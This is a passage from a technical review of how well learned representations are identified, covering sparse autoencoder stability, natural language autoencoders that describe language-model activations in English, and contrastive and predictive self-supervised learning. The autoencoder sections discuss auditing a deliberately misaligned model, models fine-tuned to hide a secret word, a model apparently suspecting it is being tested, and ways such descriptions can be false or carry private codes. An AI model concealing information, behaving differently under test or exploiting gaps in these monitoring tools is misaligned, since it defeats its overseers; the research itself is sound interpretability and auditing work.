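Choi and colleagues removed the trained encoder. Their method instead searches for the best sparse code for each observation under the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary. Another term in the training objective discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions. Across 36 settings on two language models and two image models, the average cosine between paired directions was 0.84, which is 2% above the best competing method. The average correlation between paired code entries was 0.78, which is 13% above the best competing method. Training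 is slower, and the researchers have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

### Ordering the features

None of these methods fixes the order of the features. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tried to impose an order by extending nested dropout, which ordered the axes of the linear autoencoder by also training on shortened codes. The features that reduce the loss most should therefore come first.

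According to one theorem, under the spark condition, every optimal solution recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. A small example contradicts this. Suppose half the observations are (1, 0) and half are (0.6, 0.8), each code may have one nonzero entry, and the objective gives equal weight to the loss with the first feature alone and the loss with both features. The true dictionary has a loss of 0 with both features and 0.5 with only the first, so its average is 0.25. If the first feature instead points halfway between the two directions and represents every observation, the loss is 0.2 in both cases, so this incorrect dictionary has a lower average loss than the true one. In the linear autoencoder, a single solution could minimise every term of the objective, but a sparse code may have to compromise between terms, so the theorem needs a further condition.

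Ordered SAEs still worked well on artificial data with 100 true features. Their average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE, and agreement between seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, different runs put their features in similar orders, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early features were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, an existing method that trains on only a few of the possible prefix lengths, but ordered SAEs were less stable when averaged over all features.

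The late features may have learned little. When Wang, Quach and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different text collections from the same seed, the feature orders agreed almost perfectly. They suspect this is because the late features had hardly moved from their starting values.

### The model's own units or a useful description?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues reply that much of the instability is avoidable, and that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. They also found that features with similar directions in two runs usually have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired features' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and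 pairs with cosines below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues is better evidence that stable features reflect something real. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Many features still received convincing automatic explanations, but hardly any were stable, so the failure was visible from stability and not from the explanations.

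Stable features may not be the model's basic units. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained with their own, unusually consistent method. A single feature for golden retrievers in the small dictionary corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, including features for fur, tails and puppies. Both dictionaries can be stable across seeds even though they divide the concept differently, and the reconstruction loss doesn't determine which size is right. A larger dictionary can reconstruct better without being closer to the units the model uses.

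The theorems that connect an SAE's stability across training runs to its correctness assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, which satisfy this assumption, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Real activations may instead lie on curved surfaces, with no such directions to find. An SAE would then have to approximate these surfaces with flat patches, which different runs can place differently. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) avoids the assumption by studying the best dictionaries for any kind of data, but such results describe the dictionary rather than how the data were generated.

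As with the cell images, researchers can test a detector on new data, but a claim about how the model works needs more support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. The riskiest claims are that a model doesn't represent something. A model may represent deception even if a dictionary contains no feature for it, because a single run regularly misses interpretable features that other runs find.

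## Autoencoders whose code is English text

To interpret a feature of a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to study the texts that activate it. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA avoids this step because its code is a few short paragraphs of English. Its observations are again activations of a language model. Its encoder, the verbalizer, is a second language model that writes a description of an activation. Its decoder, the reconstructor, is a third language model that reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

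Suppose the original model is processing a history of the Korean court that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". The verbalizer receives only the activation at the last token, not the passage. A good description might be that the text is a formal chronicle and that the name of the Joseon dynasty is incomplete. The loss depends only on what the reconstructor outputs when given the description, so it does not require the words to keep their usual meanings, even though a code in English seems to have a fixed meaning that an image autoencoder's coordinates lack.

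### Training through text

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a simple learned map turns its own activation after the last word into the reconstruction. Let x be an activation rescaled to length 1, z its description and g the reconstructor. The loss is

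L = E‖x − g(z)‖²

where the average also covers the different descriptions that the verbalizer might write, since it samples its words at random.

A fresh copy of a language model has never been given an activation in place of a token, so its first descriptions are nonsense. In some early runs that started this way, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a supervised warm start. They gave passages to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. Its answers were largely summaries of the passages. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

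The main stage of training uses reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each gets a reward of −‖x − g(z)‖². If four descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the description with error 0.3 more likely and the one with error 0.5 less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activation from each description. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the log of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Anthropic studied.

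A penalty keeps the text readable. Write f(z|x) for the probability that the verbalizer gives to a description, and f₀ for the same probability just after the warm start. Leaving aside a logarithm that the researchers apply to the reward, the verbalizer maximises

E[−‖x − g(z)‖²] − β · KL(f ‖ f₀),

where KL is the divergence from the section on variational autoencoders and β sets the strength of the penalty. Garbled text was very unlikely after the warm start, so producing it is expensive.

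### Why the text need not be true

Take an NLA that only has to handle two activations, one from a passage about dogs and one from a passage about cakes, each equally common. Here are three ways to describe them:

| Dog passage | Cake passage | Highest possible FVE |
|---|---|---|
| "About dogs" | "About cakes" | 1 |
| "About cakes" | "About dogs" | 1 |
| "A piece of text" | "A piece of text" | 0 |

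The reconstructor can still use the false descriptions in the second row, because it can learn to map "about cakes" to the dog activation. The descriptions in the third row are true but don't distinguish the two passages, so the reconstructor can only output the mean activation. The loss depends on how well the text distinguishes activations, whether or not the text is true. Similarly, in every autoencoder with a learned decoder, the meanings of the codes can change without affecting the loss if the decoder changes to match.

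Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point in philosophical terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can contain that information while describing the activation wrongly.

The penalty doesn't favour truth either. If the reconstructor is held fixed, the best verbalizer for the objective above is

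f(z|x) ∝ f₀(z|x) · exp(−‖x − g(z)‖²/β).

When two descriptions reconstruct an activation equally well, the exponential is the same for both, so their relative probability is unchanged from the warm start. A false description that was ten times as likely as a true one remains ten times as likely. Similarly, Bayesian updating doesn't change the relative probability of hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The penalty therefore preserves true descriptions only if the model learned to produce them during the warm start.

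### Signs that the text is informative

In practice, the warm start teaches the verbalizer to summarise, and the descriptions carry information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which they knew something about what the activation should contain. On three Claude models, the scores rose along with the FVE during training. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% in classifying passages. A language model that could read the original passage would probably do well on all five evaluations, so they track the progress of training but don't show that an NLA reveals anything that couldn't be inferred from the passage.

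They also looked for secret codes between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. A code that relied on odd word choices would not have survived translation. However, this test would not detect the swapped descriptions of dogs and cakes, because a French translation of "about cakes" still means cakes.

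In another test, they deleted single claims from the descriptions. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern held on average but was noisy for individual passages. Truth itself may not be the reason for it, because broad claims about a passage's topic are true more often than claims about details, and information about the topic may help reconstruction most.

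Better evidence comes from uses outside the training task. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description contained a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. The descriptions also generally agreed well with the features of sparse autoencoders.

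Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to that model's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents without one in less than 3%. The verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on information about the cause in its own weights as well as on the activations. An auditor can use that information whatever its source, but the result is weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations.

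In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used NLAs to describe the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. They also found that an NLA usually works without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, so its verbalizer need not have learned the secret.

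### How often the claims are false

The descriptions also contain many invented details. In the couplet example, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and compare them with the passages. The more specific a claim was, the less often it was true:

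| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | It names a particular king | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the passage. For the Korean history, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

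These percentages cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care most about claims about what the model is planning or suspecting, which nobody can check this way. For these, Anthropic compares groups of activations. NLA descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and on less than 1% of conversations with ordinary users. Such a comparison can be informative even if many individual descriptions are wrong, as long as the errors don't differ between the groups.

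### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start is the only stage of training designed to make the descriptions true. In July 2026, two researchers tested how much this stage matters. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, using Anthropic's released code, and varied only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start. To save time and money, they used 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000, which may be why their control reached an FVE of 0.70 rather than Anthropic's 0.75.

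In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each passage and then write related statements that were entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and linked the ending to Japanese pottery. It still quoted the last word correctly, as it did for almost every passage.

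After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim for truth, with partial credit. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, because nobody knows for certain what an activation represents.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the reconstructor's warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
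| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false warm start put the reconstructor far behind the control in FVE, but reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap. A gap in truth remained, with the control's claims still about eleven times as likely to be plausible. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes this as a sign that reconstruction does not select against false claims.

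The remaining difference of 0.02 in FVE may be chance. When one of the researchers later trained another NLA with the ordinary warm start, it reached an FVE of only 0.67, slightly less than the NLA that had started from falsehoods. Someone choosing between these runs by reconstruction loss could easily have picked the one with almost no true claims.

The control's share of plausible claims also fell by almost two thirds during training, while its reconstructions improved. The formula for the best verbalizer implies that the relative probability of two descriptions changes only if they differ in how well they reconstruct the activation, so the descriptions that became more likely must on the whole have been more useful for reconstruction and less accurate. This may be because specific claims distinguish activations better than vague ones. An invented quotation in the right style can convey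 a passage's genre, tone and subject, much more than a safe statement such as "this is a historical text" does.

### What reconstruction removes

The same researchers tried two other warm starts that added irrelevant text to otherwise ordinary descriptions. In one, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", adapted from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add it every time. Reinforcement learning then removed it from all descriptions within 100 steps, about an eighth of the full training run.

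The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, yet it used up part of a description limited to 150 tokens. Replacing it with almost anything that varied between activations would have lowered the loss.

In the other experiment, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in its descriptions, for example by comparing the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. These metaphors were harder to separate from the useful text, but they also took up space. After 100 steps only 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two out of 1,000 contained the word, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

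Training for reconstruction therefore strongly discourages useless text, which gives some protection against bias from the model that writes the warm start. If Claude habitually added the same opinion to every description, training would probably remove it. But a false claim that varies with the passage can be as informative as a true one. If the verbalizer described dog passages as being about cakes, deleting the false claim would make the reconstruction worse, so reinforcement learning would keep it. Correcting the claim would also make the reconstruction worse at first, because the reconstructor would not yet have learned the new meaning.

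### How false descriptions can reconstruct so well

The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE of the NLA that started from falsehoods. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the FVE. In an ordinary NLA, the final paragraph describes the last token, and removing it ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others has little effect. They trained another NLA whose warm start contained only these final paragraphs. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the control after 780.

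Their measure of truth could easily miss such fragments. The claim that "wheat" ends a digression about Japanese pottery is false as a whole, but it contains the correct last word. So 99.3% of claims can be implausible even though the text contains much correct information.

A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. Its warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. The verbalizer quoted poorly, and FVE before reinforcement learning was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control. After reinforcement learning, both NLAs reached 0.67. By then the attempted quotations had become loose imitations, often with the right subject or tone and the right last word but wrong details. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, the NLA wrote about friendship and prudence, then repeated the passage's closing phrase.

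Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When he replaced 1,517 specific claims one at a time with false alternatives, the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But reconstructions held up under paraphrasing and failed when he masked the content words, so the reconstructor seems to use the general subject and largely ignore the specific facts.

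The researchers' other explanation is that the false claims themselves form a code. Claude's falsehoods were related to the passages, so different passages led to different falsehoods, and the reconstructor may have learned to work backwards from them. Dingeto showed that such codes can arise. He trained NLAs in small artificial settings where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, true claims kept their effect, but the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

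The released Qwen NLA shows little sign of a private code. Denamganaï had a separate language model reword the NLA's descriptions and measured how far each reconstruction moved, as a percentage of the distance between the original reconstruction and one made from another conversation's description. The median shift was 2.1%, although about one rewording in twenty caused a shift of more than 25%.

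The evidence for true fragments is thus more direct, but neither explanation has been decisively tested on the NLA that started from falsehoods. One could test them by keeping the quoted last word and replacing the false claims with those from another passage. If the reconstruction barely changed, it would depend mainly on the last word, whereas if it became much worse, the false claims would carry information too.

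### Do larger models tell fewer falsehoods?

The replication used a small and fairly old model, few documents and a warm start far worse than anyone would choose in practice. Its control NLA's claims were true much less often than those of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). The two teams used different methods to judge claims, but this comparison also suggests that FVE is a poor guide to whether claims are true.

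*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The table gives the share of claims in the descriptions that the passage contradicts or doesn't support, and how often a judge could answer questions about the passage from the description alone.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
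|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The Qwen figure means that 7.4% of claims were supported, close to the 7.6% in the replication's control, so the smaller dataset probably did not cause the control's low score. The larger models did somewhat better, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

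Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for the Claude models. The difference may come from the models or from how each team judged claims. Neither team saw training reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might, because deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

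### Can the reconstruction error expose a false claim?

Changing a claim in an NLA's description and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse may not be a reliable way to check the claim. Denamganaï tried this on conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The original descriptions reconstructed their activations better than descriptions of other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. But they did better than copies with one falsified claim, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

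Geometry explains much of this. The original reconstruction misses the true activation by an angle of about 22°. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about

√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°,

an increase of only 0.06°. Rewording the description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78° on average, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change in the facts.

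However, the experiment relies on the unedited description being true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims by Anthropic's Qwen NLA are unsupported, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, giving no reason to expect the original to win. A fairer test would edit only claims that the conversation confirms.

### Changing the objective

Lek and colleagues also point out that the usual loss does not reward some true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows this to "east or west" leaves two opposite directions whose average is zero. The best guess of length 1 then has an expected loss of 2, the same as without the description.

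Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, "east or west" settles the question, so the description now earns a reward. They trained both kinds of NLA on the same models:

| Model | Unsupported claims, usual loss | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, usual loss | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
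|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims without losing much information, so part of the problem is avoidable. But more than half of its claims were still unsupported, and its loss doesn't require the text to be true either. A decoder that removes noise can learn swapped meanings for "about dogs" and "about cakes" as easily as any other meanings.

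Dingeto's remedy uses information from outside the reconstruction. He trains the original language model so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations, then compares the verbalizer's claims with the probe's output. On Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The figure was still 95% when he edited descriptions to state falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high. The method requires changing the model under study, and it can check only facts chosen in advance.

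## Self-supervised objectives without reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder reconstructs an activation, and an image autoencoder reconstructs pixels. Many widely used encoders are instead trained by comparing codes with each other, without reconstructing anything. For example, an encoder may be trained to give similar codes to two crops of the same photograph, or to predict the code of a hidden part of a video from the code of the visible part. These methods are self-supervised, meaning that they derive their training signal from unlabelled data. Masked autoencoders are also self-supervised, but they reconstruct the hidden pixels.

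Without a decoder, training doesn't directly require the code to keep any information about the observation.

### The constant code

Let x and x̃ be two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, and suppose that training minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖².

An encoder that outputs zero for every observation has zero loss, but its code is useless. Researchers call this collapse. Training moves towards collapse even from a good code, because dividing every code by 10 divides the loss by 100.

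Contrastive learning avoids collapse by also comparing each observation with unrelated ones, called negatives. Its most common loss, InfoNCE, uses codes of length 1 and measures the similarity of two codes by their dot product. If s is the similarity between the two views and s₁, …, s_M are the similarities to M negatives, the loss is

−log [e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_M/τ))],

where the temperature τ is a constant that the designer chooses. With three negatives, a constant code makes all four similarities equal and has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. If the two views have a similarity of 1 and the negatives have a similarity of 0, the loss at τ = 0.5 is only 0.34.

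Another approach is to reward variation among the codes directly. A method called VICReg penalises code coordinates that vary too little or that are correlated with each other. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, derive a close relative of VICReg that minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²/(2σ²) − log|Σ|,

where |Σ| is the determinant of the codes' covariance matrix and σ² sets the balance between the terms. If the code is constant, or if one coordinate merely copies another, the determinant is zero and the loss is infinite. Rotating the code changes neither term, so a rotation remains undetermined.

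Methods such as BYOL and SimSiam use neither negatives nor variance terms. They add a predictor p, minimise ‖p(f(x)) − f(x̃)‖², and treat the target f(x̃) as fixed when computing the gradient, which is called a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, but it doesn't exclude collapse as a solution, because the constant code still has zero loss.

For example, let x and x̃ be numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The encoder multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the code by p. The best predictor has p = 0.8, and the loss is then 0.36w², so ordinary gradient descent shrinks w towards zero. With a stop-gradient, the gradient for w is 2pw(p − 0.8), which is zero at the best predictor, so w does not change. If p is positive but below 0.8, w grows. Mikulasch and Zenke interpret the stop-gradient as a rough way to reward codes that remain spread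 out around their predictions. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, lists another device, computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

### Predicting one code from another

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the code of a target x_t, such as a hidden region of an image, from the code of its context x_c. Its loss is the average of ‖p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)‖². Suppose that the prediction is perfect, and let A be any invertible matrix. Replace f by Af and p by ApA⁻¹, which undoes A, predicts, and applies A again. The new error is

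A·p(A⁻¹A·f(x_c)) − A·f(x_t) = A·[p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)] = 0.

*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this invariance to explain why the codes of independently trained models are often related by a linear map. However, the same cancellation works for any invertible function h, with h∘p∘h⁻¹ as the new predictor. At zero error, a sufficiently flexible JEPA therefore has as much freedom as an ordinary autoencoder, and the invariance can't explain why the map between two models' codes should be linear. Ahuja and colleagues reduced this freedom by fixing the rule that predicts the next code, but a JEPA learns that rule and can adapt it to any recoding.

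When prediction is imperfect, an error e becomes Ae, and only rotations and reflections are sure to preserve the loss. Suppose the average squared errors in two coordinates are 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 0.05. Halving the first coordinate lowers the total to 0.02. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking whatever is predicted badly, unless another term or a stop-gradient prevents it. Huang describes a related problem that arises when the context fits several different targets. The best prediction under squared error is then their average, as it was for label-trained encoders and the two roots of z². A JEPA can also lower its loss by omitting from the code whatever distinguishes the possible targets.

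Prediction errors can also make the code more identifiable. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that a predictive model recovers the true latents up to an invertible linear map and a shift if three conditions hold. The true and modelled prediction errors must both be normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, the encoder must give different observations different codes, and the predictions must cover the latent space. For example, suppose the true latent varies by 0.1 in either direction around its predicted value. In the code z³, this range has a width of 0.6 around z = 1 but 2.4 around z = 2. Assuming equal noise everywhere can therefore rule out the cubed code, which would remain possible without noise.

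One test of the theorem used images of a dot that moved according to a nonlinear rule with normal noise. A linear regression recovered the dot's true position from the code with an R² of 0.94 when the model was trained with an explicit term for spreading out the codes. A version with a stop-gradient recovered the position only approximately, although both versions had reached an R² of 0.99 on an easier task with linear motion.

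### What contrastive learning recovers

Contrastive learning has a stronger guarantee, a case of structural identifiability. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove that, under their assumptions, an encoder that minimizes the contrastive loss recovers the true latents up to a rotation or reflection (and a constant scale, if the codes aren't fixed to length 1).

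They assume that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere and that different latents always give different observations. The two views in a pair have latents z and z̃, and the probability density of z̃ given z is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve. If κ = 2, the density at z is 7.4 times the density a quarter turn away and 55 times the density at the opposite point. How often two observations occur as a pair thus depends on the angle between their latents, although the encoder receives only the observations.

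With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE measures how well the distribution implied by the codes, proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), matches the true distribution of partners. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Taking logarithms then shows that dot products between codes equal those between latents, up to a constant factor. Only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products on a sphere.

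The proof also needs an encoder flexible enough to achieve this match, and a temperature or code length that suits κ. Zimmermann and colleagues prove similar results for other latent spaces, such as boxes, where the latents are recovered up to an invertible linear map and a shift. For some pair distributions that aren't symmetric under rotation, only the order and signs of the coordinates are left undetermined, much as non-Gaussian factors remove the rotation ambiguity in independent component analysis. The researchers think real pairs are unlikely to follow the assumed distribution exactly, but report that recovery stayed close to linear in experiments that severely violated this assumption.

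### When pairs never vary some factors

In Zimmermann and colleagues' model, an observation's partner can have any latent. Real training pairs are much more limited, because cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog never turns it into a photograph of a truck.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost every first point in a pair, the second can fall in any region of latent space that has positive probability under the data distribution. The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because its density is positive everywhere. If some factors never vary within a pair, the condition fails.

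Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that if the latents are points on a globe and both members of a pair always have the same latitude, some distorted codes have a strictly lower loss than any correct one. Their example moves every point slightly towards the nearer pole. The points (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), whose first coordinate is the height above the equator, have a similarity of 0.36. Multiplying the other two coordinates by 0.9 and rescaling each point to length 1 raises the similarity to 0.41. This increase in similarity is proportional to the size of the distortion, and it lowers the loss. The distortion also spreads the codes less evenly, which raises the loss, but for a small distortion the rise is much smaller than the fall, so the total loss decreases.

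They tested this with a three-dimensional sphere of latents and five processes for turning latents into observations. The encoder was either a general-purpose network or one tailored to undo each process. The table gives the R² of a linear regression between codes and latents, averaged over five runs.

| Process | General network, all factors vary | General network, one factor fixed | General network, one fixed, corrected loss | Tailored encoder, one fixed |
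|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Separately rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Fixing one factor ruined the general network's recovery in most cases, even when the observation was the latent itself. In that case the general network's loss was 5.71 and the tailored encoder's was 6.06, so picking the one with the lower loss would have given the worse code.

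The value 5.71 also suggests what the general network had learned. With 2,000 negatives and the temperature of 0.3 that the researchers used, a code that gives both members of every pair the same point, and is spread evenly over the sphere, has a loss of about

log 2000 + log(0.3 · sinh(1/0.3)) − 1/0.3 = 7.60 + 1.43 − 3.33 = 5.70.

Such a code can depend only on latitude, which is all the pair shares. To cover the sphere evenly, the code would have to wind around it like yarn around a ball. A linear regression could not recover latitude from this code, even though the code contains it.

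An experiment with ten latent dimensions fits this explanation. When the observation was a linear function of the latents, fixing one dimension reduced the R² from 0.97 to 0.02, but fixing nine reduced it only to 0.30. Nine shared factors nearly fill the sphere, so spreading them evenly requires less distortion than spreading one.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the representation is for. Von Kügelgen and co-authors proved earlier, as Zaliaduonis and colleagues mention, that contrastive learning can recover the factors shared within pairs as a block, without separating them from each other. Losing the crop and the colour balance may suit someone who wants to recognise dogs, but anyone who wants distances between codes to match distances in the world cannot rely on the training loss for that.

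### A corrected loss that still does not choose

The mismatch arises because the negatives come from the whole sphere while the partners come from a single circle of latitude. Zaliaduonis and colleagues therefore draw the negatives from that circle too. They prove that every rotation or reflection of the true latents then reaches the lowest possible loss.

Other codes have the same loss. Since the corrected loss compares only points on the same latitude, turning each circle of latitude by a different angle twists the globe but doesn't change the loss. In the experiments, the corrected loss raised the general network's R² to between 0.60 and 0.65 in most cases, well short of full recovery. When the observation was the latent itself, it lowered the tailored encoder's R² from 0.99 to 0.71.

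The correction is also hard to apply, because finding negatives with the same fixed factors requires knowing those factors. Using further crops and recolourings of the same image as negatives can approximate it. The tailored encoders are no easier to obtain outside a simulation, since the one for the spiral, for example, had the correct number of turns built in.

To see whether architecture also matters for real images, Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained three networks of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer that divides an image into 4×4-pixel patches, and a plain network without built-in assumptions about images. They trained each network with each of three sets of image changes for 200 passes through the data, and repeated every setting five times. They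 then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the class from the code.

The convolutional network did best and the plain network worst under all three sets of changes. The gap between these two was moderate when the pairs varied in every available way, and grew substantially when the researchers left out cropping. These results agree with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because convolutional networks usually classify images better than plain ones under any training method, and CIFAR-10 has no known latents to compare the codes with. Only the growth in the gap bears on the diversity condition, and cropping may be useful for other reasons.

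### Models with a softmax output

A language model such as GPT-2 computes a code f(x) for the text so far and compares it with a vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula is called a softmax, and the dot products in it are called logits. Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes instead of tokens.

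Roeder and co-authors proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that the codes of such models are identifiable up to an invertible linear map. The argument is short. For any token y and a reference token y₀,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model with f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, it gives the same value on the left. Choose as many tokens y as the code has dimensions, and write the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix L, with L′ for the second model. Then L·f(x) = L′·f′(x), and therefore

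f(x) = L⁻¹L′·f′(x).

The matrix L⁻¹L′ doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two codes for every text. The output step only takes dot products, so unlike an autoencoder's decoder, it can't undo a nonlinear recoding.

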